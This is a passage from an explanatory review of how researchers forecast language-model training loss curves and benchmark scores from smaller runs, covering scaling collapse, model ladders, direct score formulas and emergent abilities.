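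The two formulas differ more when used to choose a schedule. Luo and colleagues used their formula to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss, and in real training runs the result beat cosine by more than 0.02 in loss. It resembled warmup-stable-decay, although they had fitted the formula without any runs of that kind. They prove that the same search with the older formula ends in a degenerate schedule. A formula can predict the loss of ordinary schedules to within a fraction of a percent and still be unreliable for finding the best one, because the search moves towards schedules where the formula's errors are largest.

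Long forecasts also depend on the exponent of the fitted curve. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the loss should fall with an exponent of one third in a measure of training time based on the learning-rate schedule, and finds a good match in the Pythia models. The fit in the table has an exponent of 0.55. If a curve with an exponent of one third matched the table's constant-rate curve at 20,000 and 40,000 steps, its predicted loss at 400,000 steps would be 0.03 lower.

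### When curves of different sizes coincide

A finished small run also shows what the rest of a large run should look like. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, measured each run's progress as the fraction x of its planned length, and divided its excess loss by the excess loss at the end:

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L∞) / (L(1) − L∞)

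On these axes, the curves for models of different sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another, an effect called collapse. When the learning rate decayed, these curves differed less over much of the run than the unscaled curves of a single model trained with different random seeds. The models were small, with about 10 to 80 million parameters, and learned to predict image data or chess moves.

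The Chinchilla formula explains why this happens at a constant learning rate. With the best split of compute, the extra loss from limited model size and the extra loss from limited data are always in the ratio β to α. After a fraction x of the run, the data term is x^(−β) times its final value and the size term is unchanged. So

ℓ(x) = (β + α · x^(−β)) / (α + β)

and the model size has dropped out. If α and β are both 0.35, every model's excess loss halfway through the run is 1.14 times its final excess loss. Lowering the learning rate changes the shape of the curve, but Qiu and colleagues show that it does so in nearly the same way for every size.

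A small run can then be used to forecast a large run's final loss. Suppose the small run's excess loss at the halfway point was 1.3 times its final value, and a large run with the same schedule has a loss of 2.35 at halfway and an irreducible loss of 1.7. The large run's excess loss is 2.35 - 1.7 = 0.65, so its final excess should be 0.65/1.3 = 0.50 and its final loss 2.20. This forecast includes the late drop in loss because the small run's loss dropped late too.

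In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They identify three things that must match between the runs: the shape of the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and the fraction of the run over which the training algorithm in effect averages its updates. That fraction depends on the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and amount of data. The Llama 2 models, which Meta trained with different numbers of tokens per parameter, do not collapse. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) reports that collapse can still occur when the batch size changes during the run.

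Comparing a run's loss with the rescaled curve of a smaller model gives developers a sensitive check on the run while it is in progress. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters, its loss visibly rose only after 90 percent of the run. But it had started to drift from the rescaled curve of a model with 500 million parameters at around 60 percent, just when the job restarted on a different allocation of chips. The comparison led them to a numerical fault in the loss code that appeared only at certain batch sizes per chip. After they fixed the fault and restarted from before the drift, the loss followed the smaller model's curve.

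A run that leaves the shared curve doesn't always have a fault. Some of their larger models also left it late in training when loss was measured on the training text, but their loss on held-out text kept following the curve.

They also used partial runs to choose a value for weight decay. They trained models with 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters at several values, stopped early, and predicted each final loss by aligning the partial curve with a reference fitted to models with 111 million parameters. With these predictions, they could choose a value almost as good as the best one after 30 percent of training for the smaller model and 10 percent for the larger one. Choosing the run with the lowest loss at that point failed for the smaller model.

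### One law for the whole curve

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, combine collapse with the scaling law for final loss. Collapse gives the shape of the curve and the scaling law gives its height:

L(x) − L_offset = Φ(x) · (L∞ + a · C^(−b) − L_offset)

Φ(x) is the shared curve, which equals 1 at the end of the run, and C is the run's total compute. L_offset is the level from which Bu and colleagues measure the height of the curves. Earlier work set it to the irreducible loss or to zero, while they choose the value that makes the curves coincide best. They also fit the number of early steps to leave out, because training behaves differently at the start. At any fixed fraction of the run, the loss is then a power law in compute with the same exponent b, so every checkpoint helps to estimate b.

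The main test used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters were used to predict the whole loss curve of a model with 7 billion, with an error below 0.5 percent throughout. The average error was 0.16 percent, compared with 1.06 percent using Qiu and colleagues' normalisation and 0.71 percent using a version closer to Bergsma and colleagues'. However, the extrapolation factor was only about 3.

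A harder test used published data from Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, by far the largest model in the study, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for each token. Bu and colleagues used Microsoft's scaling law for final loss. They fitted the shared curve to five smaller models and to the first 3 of the large run's 95 checkpoints, all taken before training was 23 percent complete. The extrapolation factor was about 130. The forecast was off by 0.34 percent on average and 0.68 percent at most on the other 92 checkpoints, and the predicted final loss was within 0.3 percent of the actual value.

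These percentages overstate the forecast's accuracy, because most of the loss is irreducible. In Microsoft's formula, the final loss is about 0.80, of which 0.70 is irreducible. An error of 0.3 percent is therefore about 2 percent of the excess loss, which corresponds to roughly 13 percent of the run's compute. That is still a good forecast for a run of this size, though Bu and colleagues made it after the run had finished.

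They also applied the law to DataDecide, a public collection of models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained on 25 datasets. For one of these datasets, the average deviation was 0.31 to 1.32 percent, depending on the validation text, and the largest deviations were 3.5 to 6.9 percent. These deviations mostly measure how well the law describes finished runs, because the fit included checkpoints from the second half of training.

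Bu and colleagues also report collapse for quantities other than loss. One is benchmark accuracy, after a transformation that stretches the scale near its limits. Others are measures of image quality in models that handle both text and images, and parameter norms, which measure the overall size of the parameters. They found a few outliers, such as the part of a mixture-of-experts model that assigns tokens to experts.

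All of this requires a set of runs designed to match. Bu and colleagues keep the number of tokens per parameter and the shape of the schedule fixed, and lower the peak learning rate and weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. They also recommend fairly large models, for example at least 2 billion parameters when training on 20 tokens per parameter. Their theory doesn't guarantee that the curves will coincide, because it has to assume that one of the fitted constants is the same at every size.

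### What the early curve cannot show

Training loss sometimes spikes, and no smooth formula predicts when. Most runs recover, but some do so late or need a restart from an earlier checkpoint. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* left one run out of a comparison with theory because its loss spiked and recovered only late. According to Arize, Microsoft published a pretraining curve with its spikes left in and said that the run recovered from each one without intervention. A reference curve can help developers judge whether a run has recovered from a spike.

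Developers also often change the training data towards the end of a run. *MiniCPM* (2024) trained on about 1 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then added high-quality fine-tuning data while lowering the rate. Both changes affect the loss, but the formulas account only for the learning rate. *OctoThinker* (2025) followed a single stable stage with three alternative final stages, which used long reasoning examples, short ones or a mixture. The three models shared the same early curve, so that curve could not have shown how they would differ. A cool-down branch can test such a change in advance if it uses the planned data.

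Comparing runs early can be misleading when some methods start slowly. With the constants from the table, a 10,000-step run ends at 2.98 with a cosine schedule and 2.92 with a constant learning rate. At 100,000 steps the order reverses, with 2.67 for cosine and 2.71 for the constant rate, so a short trial would pick the wrong schedule for a long run. Bergsma and colleagues saw curves cross similarly when they varied the batch size without adjusting weight decay. When they adjusted weight decay to keep the averaging period the same, the curves stayed in order, and a quarter of the run was enough to find the best batch size.

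Predicting each run's final loss avoids this problem if the developer has a reference curve for each method. To get a curve for a new training algorithm or architecture, someone first has to train a small model to the end. The forecast then assumes that the large model's curve will have the same shape.

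## How is a benchmark score predicted from small models?

The two main ways to predict a benchmark score are to predict the loss and convert it into a score, or to fit a curve directly to the scores of smaller models. Both methods have come within a point or two of the true score on some tests and missed others by five points or more. Averages over many tests are easier to predict than single tests.

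### Two routes from compute to score

The two-step route first predicts the loss with Chinchilla's formula, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. This loss can be measured on general text or on the benchmark itself. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the model each question followed by the correct answer. Their "task loss" is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

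The second step converts loss into a score with an S-shaped curve:

score(L) = b − a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

As the loss falls, the score rises from about b − a, which is roughly what guessing would give, towards b, which is usually close to 100 percent. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of this rise, and k sets how steep the rise is.

The direct route leaves out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, use

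−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the score as a fraction and C is compute. If −ln Q is 2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, the score goes from 14 percent to 37, 61 and then 78 percent at 10²⁵ FLOP. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero. With four options, guessing gives 25 percent, so a score of 70 percent becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.6.

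The direct formula has two constants to fit for each benchmark, while the two-step route has nine. But the direct formula, like the loss curve L(C), applies only to models trained with the same number of tokens per parameter.

### How an error in the loss carries over to the score

In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday scene. For this test, Bhagia and colleagues fitted a = 0.73, b = 0.99, k = 12.74 and L₀ = 0.77. The table uses their curve to show the effect of a developer forecasting a task loss that is 0.02 too low.

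| True task loss | True score | Predicted score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 29.7% | 30.7% | 1.0 |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 67.1% | 4.6 |
| 0.62 | 89.6% | 91.5% | 1.9 |

A small error in loss shifts the predicted score by more than four times as many points in the middle of the curve as at the top row. The curve's steepest slope is a·k/4, which is 2.3 points per 0.01 of loss for HellaSwag but only 0.5 points for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The loss forecast for CommonsenseQA can therefore be much less accurate for the same error in score.

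Bhagia and colleagues also tried a measure that includes the wrong answers, since a model's choice depends on the probabilities it assigns to all the options. When they used its true value for the large models, this measure predicted scores slightly better than task loss, with an average error of 2.75 percent instead of 3.6. But its values lie so close together that small errors in predicting it became large errors in the score. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that scores 83 percent. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the error on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was 0.6 points with task loss and 9.0 with this measure.

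### The GPT-4 forecast on HumanEval

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 took the direct route. HumanEval asks a model to write short Python functions, and OpenAI fitted the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−(average over problems of ln pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

The smaller models used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began.

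The formula uses the logarithm of each problem's pass rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero. OpenAI therefore kept only the problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to the report, forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

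An average of logarithms also differs from the benchmark score. If a model has a pass rate of 0.9 on one problem and 0.1 on another, its score is 50 percent, but the average logarithm is −1.20, which corresponds to a pass rate of 30 percent. Two models with the same average logarithm can therefore have different scores. GPT-4 scored 67 percent on all of HumanEval, and predicting that number would have required converting the average logarithm into a score and estimating results for the 15 missing problems. The forecast is still good evidence that performance on problems of moderate difficulty can follow a power law over three orders of magnitude of compute.

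### Grouping questions by difficulty

Dividing a test by difficulty can also help when every pass rate is measurable. In the invented test below, half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each half follows the direct formula exactly, with −ln Q halving at each step.

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 1.8% | 31.2% |
| 100 | 77.9% | 13.5% | 45.7% |
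| 10,000 | 88.2% | 36.8% | 62.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 93.9% | 60.7% | 77.3% |

A developer who fits the direct formula to the whole-test scores in the first two rows will predict 70 percent for the last row. This is about 7 points too low, because the average of two such curves usually doesn't follow the same formula. Fitting the halves separately gives the right answer.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, turn this idea into a forecasting method. They group a benchmark's tasks by how performance on them changes as compute grows, and keep the groups that follow a regular trend. They fit a curve to each remaining group, predict the score on this subset of tasks, and use a second fitted function to convert it into a score for the full benchmark. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average prediction error across eight benchmarks was 1.55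 percent.

That is a very good result for single benchmarks at this size. The method still depends on the relationship between the tasks in the subset and those left out staying stable. If a larger model solves tasks that all the small models failed, the conversion to the full score will be wrong even if the forecast for the subset is right.

### Averages over many tests

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. Many of the runs were "over-trained", meaning that the model saw more text than the best split of compute would call for. Developers often do this because a smaller model is cheaper to use afterwards. To cover such runs, Gadre and colleagues wrote the loss as

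L = E + (a · M^η + b · M^(−η)) · C^(−η)

where M is the number of tokens per parameter. Changing M raises or lowers the curve but leaves the exponent η the same. They fitted this formula to five small runs and predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. The error was 0.7 percent, and the target run used 300 times as much compute as the five small runs together.

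For the second step, they related the loss to the average share of wrong answers over 17 tests:

error rate = ε − k · e^(−γL)

Predicting the error rate required larger models than predicting the loss. The researchers added a 1.4-billion-parameter run to the fit and predicted the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, whose training took about 20 times as much compute as all the runs in the fit combined. The forecast's relative error was 0.05 percent with the added run and 10.64 percent without it. Fitting the loss took about 100 hours of chip time, and fitting the error rate took about 1,000.

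The 0.05 percent error was probably partly luck. It came from models trained on one of the three text collections, and the errors for the other two were 0.14 and 2.94 percent. The error for the over-trained 1.4-billion-parameter model was 3.6 percent.

Individual tests were much harder to predict than the average. The relative error for HellaSwag was between 26 and 82 percent, depending on the training text. These errors are relative to the share of wrong answers, so if a model gets 25 percent of questions wrong, an error of 80 percent is 20 percentage points. The average can still be accurate because forecasts that are too high on some tests cancel those that are too low on others. A forecast of the average can guide a decision about a general-purpose model, but it tells little to a developer who needs a certain level on, say, science questions.

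The choice of tests also helped, because Gadre and colleagues used only tests on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. Scores on other tests can scale less regularly, and the meta-analysis *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases.

### The model ladder

Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores on individual tests. Their "ladder" consists of 16 small runs, with four model sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens. The small models had the same architecture and training data as the targets. The whole ladder used 3.2 percent as much compute as the smaller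 target and 1.3 percent as much as the larger one. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder.

They fitted the first step to the 16 finished runs and the second to the final models and about 1,400 intermediate checkpoints. Checkpoints work for the second step because models of different sizes and at different stages of training fell on nearly the same curve of score against task loss. The table gives the errors of the complete forecasts. The last two columns are for a version that uses loss on general web text instead of task loss.

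| Benchmark | Error in task loss, 7B | Score error in points, 7B | Score error in points, 13B | With general loss, 7B | With general loss, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
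| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Forecasts using task loss were within about 2 points on the first four tests but off by 8 to 11 points on the two ARC tests of school science questions. On ARC, the first step predicted too high a loss, so the second step predicted too low a score. The loss forecast for CommonsenseQA was about as bad as for ARC-Easy, but the CommonsenseQA score changes less with loss, so the score forecast was off by only about 3 points.

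General loss gave the smaller average error over the eight tests (2.0 and 3.5 points, compared with 3.8 and 4.2 for task loss), mainly because it did much better on ARC. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss, partly because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag. Luck affects those results less because each test has more than 10,000 questions, while the others have 500 to 2,400. The researchers also expect general loss to predict scores poorly on tests from unfamiliar subjects. These reasons are sensible, but they came after the results for the large models were known, and a developer making a real forecast has to choose a measure beforehand.

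The small models can be used to identify some of the tests where predictions are likely to be less accurate. The second step tended to have larger errors on tests where the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated most across its last ten checkpoints. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and WinoGrande out of the main set of tests because their results were noisier.

A ladder of small models gives a worse forecast when it is trained with less compute. Cutting the ladder's compute to 0.1 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3 to about 12 percent. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer. The full ladder also predicted the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model to within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, at an extrapolation factor of almost 600.

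All these scores use a format in which the model assigns a probability to each answer separately and the most probable answer counts as its choice. In the more familiar exam format, the prompt lists all the options and the model outputs a letter. Models with fewer than several billion parameters usually score near chance in this format, so a ladder of small models provides no trend to extrapolate. Bhagia and colleagues could predict MMLU scores in the exam format to within 0.4 points, but only by using checkpoints from the target runs, taken up to halfway through the 7-billion-parameter run and a quarter of the way through the 13-billion-parameter run.

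### Getting more from each small run

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, also predict the loss first and then use it to predict the score, mainly to make better use of small runs. They trained 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters. On most of their benchmarks, a model needed more than 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to beat guessing, so only three of the 12 finished models gave useful scores, too few to show the shape of a curve. But all 12 had a usable loss, and checkpoints from the larger runs provided many more pairs of loss and score.

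Their two formulas are simpler than those of the ladder. Loss is a power law in compute with no floor, and the score is a straight line in the loss:

score = w₀ + w₁ · L

The line was fitted only to checkpoints that scored at least 5 points above chance. Across six benchmarks that included code, general knowledge and reasoning, the relative prediction errors were within 5 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and within 10 percent for a 13-billion-parameter model.

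The extrapolation factors were only about 5 and 10. A straight line will eventually predict scores above 100 percent, but this may not matter over such a short distance. The 13-billion-parameter model had about half as many training tokens per parameter as the small models. A formula based on compute alone can't account for that difference, which may explain some of the larger error for the 13-billion-parameter model.

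A single loss is not enough to predict a benchmark score when the mix of training data varies. If a developer adds more code to the data, loss on code may fall while loss on ordinary text rises. The average loss may then stay the same even though the model's abilities are quite different. Chen and colleagues therefore predicted separate losses for five kinds of text and used a very small neural network to turn them into a score. For models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and various shares of code, most errors were below 10 percent. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where errors were 20 to 30 percent. TriviaQA scores rose from below 12 to over 28 as models grew from 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the study had too few models in that range to trace the increase.

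When all the models had the same data mixture, the single average loss gave better forecasts than the five separate losses. The five losses rose and fell together, so they added no information but gave the network more opportunity to fit noise.

### Apple's direct law

Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting the loss first is unnecessary and makes forecasts of benchmark scores worse. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and measured their scores on 12 benchmarks. For the main test, they fitted the direct formula to runs that used 20 tokens per parameter and up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They ignored runs that scored less than 5 points above chance.

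The average error was 2.0 points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, 0.7 on ARC-Challenge, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A more flexible formula, with extra constants that let the trend change slope once, had a higher average error of 2.5 points, though it did better on several benchmarks.

They then compared the direct formula with two versions of the two-step route, using the same runs and the same limit on compute.

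| Method | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Direct formula | 1.5 |
| Direct formula with one change of slope | 2.0 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to score | 4.4 |
| Two steps, S-shaped curve from loss to score | 4.7 |

Their explanation is that the second step amplifies small errors in the loss predicted by the first. On ARC-Challenge, the two-step S-curve fit the small runs better than the direct formula with a change of slope, but it predicted the large runs less accurately.

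For models with different numbers of tokens per parameter, the right-hand side of the direct formula becomes A/N^α + B/D^β. This version had an average error of 1.8 points on runs with more compute or more tokens per parameter than those used to fit it. The direct route can therefore handle over-trained models too, but it needs four constants instead of two.

The basic formula assumes that a model with unlimited compute would score 100 percent. Benchmarks often contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions, so the real limit may be lower, and Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of the formula that estimates it. The constants also depend on the training data. When the researchers trained models only on a general collection of web text, with little code or mathematics, scores on eight general tests still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics tests stayed near chance.

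### Is one step better than two?

Both papers in favour of two steps compare the method with a direct forecast, but neither used the formula from Apple. Chen and colleagues modelled the score itself as a power law in compute, which has no ceiling and cannot take an S-shape. Bhagia and colleagues merged their two formulas into one with seven constants and fitted it to only the 16 finished runs, because they could no longer use the checkpoints. They report an average error of more than 30 points, but the merged formula did worse than the two-step method on only four of the eight tests, so a few failed fits must account for most of that average. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted formula predicted that model size made no difference. These comparisons show that direct forecasts can fail badly with an unsuitable formula or too little data, but they don't establish that two steps are better.

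The comparison by Krajewski and colleagues is fairer because both routes use the same runs and reasonable formulas, but it extrapolates by a factor of at most 6.7. Their two-step forecasts were off by more than 4 points even at this small factor, while the ladder was off by 3.8 points on average at a factor of about 80. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks and models differed, but it suggests that a two-step forecast can be more accurate than the versions they tested.

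Results on individual tests are also mixed. The direct formula had an error of 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge, compared with 10.4 for the ladder's forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model. On HellaSwag, the direct formula was less accurate than the ladder (an error of 3.0 points compared with 1.2), even though it extrapolated by a much smaller factor.

Errors in the two steps don't always compound. On WinoGrande, the ladder's second step was off by 23.7 percent when given the true loss of the 7-billion-parameter model, but the complete forecast was off by only 8.9 percent because the two steps' errors partly cancelled. A developer can't rely on this cancellation, but the number of steps alone doesn't determine which forecast is better.

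The direct formula is simpler and better supported by evidence for a family of models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, provided the small runs already score well above chance. Predicting the loss first, and then the score from the loss, makes more sense when few of the small models beat chance, because checkpoints then supply most of the usable data. It also shows which step went wrong when a forecast fails. The main difficulty is choosing the loss. The probability of the correct answer is an obvious measure for a multiple-choice question, but a programming problem has many correct solutions, and Krajewski and colleagues point out that it is unclear which loss to use for those problems.

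### Learning the shape from past runs

All these formulas fix the shape of the curve in advance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network, NeuNeu, to continue a model's accuracy curve. NeuNeu takes the run's scores so far, the compute used between them, and the probabilities the model currently gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. It predicts a range of likely scores at a chosen later point in the run.

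Hu and colleagues trained the network on 144 public training runs from the DataDecide collection. The runs covered six model sizes and 24 datasets, and each had scores on 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 accuracy curves. During training, they randomly removed 40 percent of the points from these curves so that the network would learn to handle missing points.

NeuNeu was tested on runs left out of its training, predicting the last 80 percent of each run from the first 20 percent. Some of these runs differed from the training runs only in their random seed, and others used a new dataset. The hardest cases were Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, since NeuNeu had been trained only on models with up to 1 billion. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted separately to each task. In another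 test, 13 of the 66 tasks were withheld during training, and NeuNeu still predicted these better than S-shaped curves fitted to them.

The S-curves had an advantage in this comparison because they were given the run's true loss at the later point, which a real forecast would have to estimate. But they did not use the run's own early scores, so they could not adjust for a model that was unusually good or bad at a task for its loss. Hu and colleagues also trained a version of their network that uses only the early scores, and it achieved about 90 percent of the improvement. The token probabilities accounted for the rest. An existing network for extending learning curves of all kinds also used the early scores but did only about as well as the S-curves, so training on language-model runs seems to matter too.

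Some of the errors are small partly because the scores hardly change. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training runs gives an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-curves and 2.0 for NeuNeu. NeuNeu's gain is larger on HellaSwag, where its error is 0.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the S-curves and 6.6 for always predicting the average.

NeuNeu's ranges were meant to contain 80 percent of the true scores, and they contained 77.6 percent. A developer can use such a range to decide whether a forecast is precise enough to act on. When Hu and colleagues used the forecasts to pick which of two runs would finish with the higher score, NeuNeu was right 76.6 percent of the time and the S-curves 63.7 percent.

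Unlike the ladder or the direct formula, this method needs the first fifth of the target run, so it can help a team decide whether to continue the run but not whether to start it. Hu and colleagues have tested it only on multiple-choice tasks, and scores for writing code or long solutions may develop differently.

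## Why do some scores stay flat, jump or fall as models grow?

A benchmark score can stay at zero or at chance as models grow and then rise steeply, even while the loss falls smoothly. Other scores get worse before they get better. The S-shaped curves from the previous section can describe a flat stretch followed by a rise, but a developer can only locate the rise if some of the small runs have reached it. If every small run scores zero, a rise at ten times the compute fits the data as well as a rise at ten thousand times.

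### Abilities that small models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of examples, including these three.

| Test | Compute at which models still score near zero or near chance | Compute at which a model does clearly better |
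|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication (GPT-3 models) | Below 2 × 10²² FLOP | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | About 10²² FLOP | 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Word in Context, on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | About 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last example shows how a flat score can mislead researchers. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later beat chance without such a change.

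Training techniques can show the same pattern. In one study that Wei and colleagues cite, training models to follow written instructions made them worse at new tasks at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP and below, and better at 10²³. (Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different architecture, so the threshold is not a fixed property of the technique.)

### How all-or-nothing marking creates a jump

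*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that these jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right | −ln of that chance |
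|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.5 |

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right. Raising a model's chance of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 points to its score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, half as large an increase, adds 49. A small test makes the jump look sharper, because a model with a 0.1 percent chance of answering each question correctly will score exactly zero on a 200-question test about four times out of five.

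The last column shows why the direct formula from the previous section can work on such tests. The score is p¹⁰, so −ln of the score is 10 times −ln p, and −ln p is the loss on a token. If the loss follows a power law, −ln of the score does too. But the formula is only useful once the small models have a measurable score.

Real tokens are not independent, so Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens to change, add or remove to get the right answer, scores improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. Even the smallest model did better than chance under the strict marking when they used more questions.

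They also found that over 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. Both are among the most common metrics in BIG-Bench, so this is weaker evidence that the choice of metric causes the jumps. A better test used Google's LaMDA models, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. The researchers also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

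Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answer fell as small models grew, even though their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### Why a smoother metric is not enough

A smooth metric only helps forecasters if they can convert it back into the score people care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on a word-unscrambling task and found that edit distance was only weakly related to the share of exactly correct answers, so a developer could forecast edit distance perfectly and still get that share wrong.

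Strict marking explains many jumps, but some remain when researchers change the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' results during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found a jump in the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

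Chance differences between training runs may explain some of the other jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers cases in which runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two groups, one good at the task and one bad. If a larger model is more likely to land in the good group, the average score over many runs rises smoothly with size, but a developer who trains only one model of each size will see a sudden jump.

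Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, because the score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It gets the question right if the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but gets it wrong if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6.

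A larger model can have a lower loss on the right answer and still score worse. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.06 and 0.08. The loss on the right answer drops from 3.9 to 2.8, but the larger model chooses the wrong answer. This example is realistic because the study found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rise together as compute grows.

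The researchers measured the effect on five families of models and 12 benchmarks by calculating, for each question, the correlation between the models' scores and compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when they used the log-probability of the right answer as the score. That share fell to about 40 percent when they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the listed answers, and it fell further when they marked each question right or wrong.

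Switching to the Brier score didn't restore the correlation, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. The switch can remove a jump from a graph without making the result easier to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer on every question. They haven't shown that this works, and the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one.

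### How often do scores follow a simple curve?

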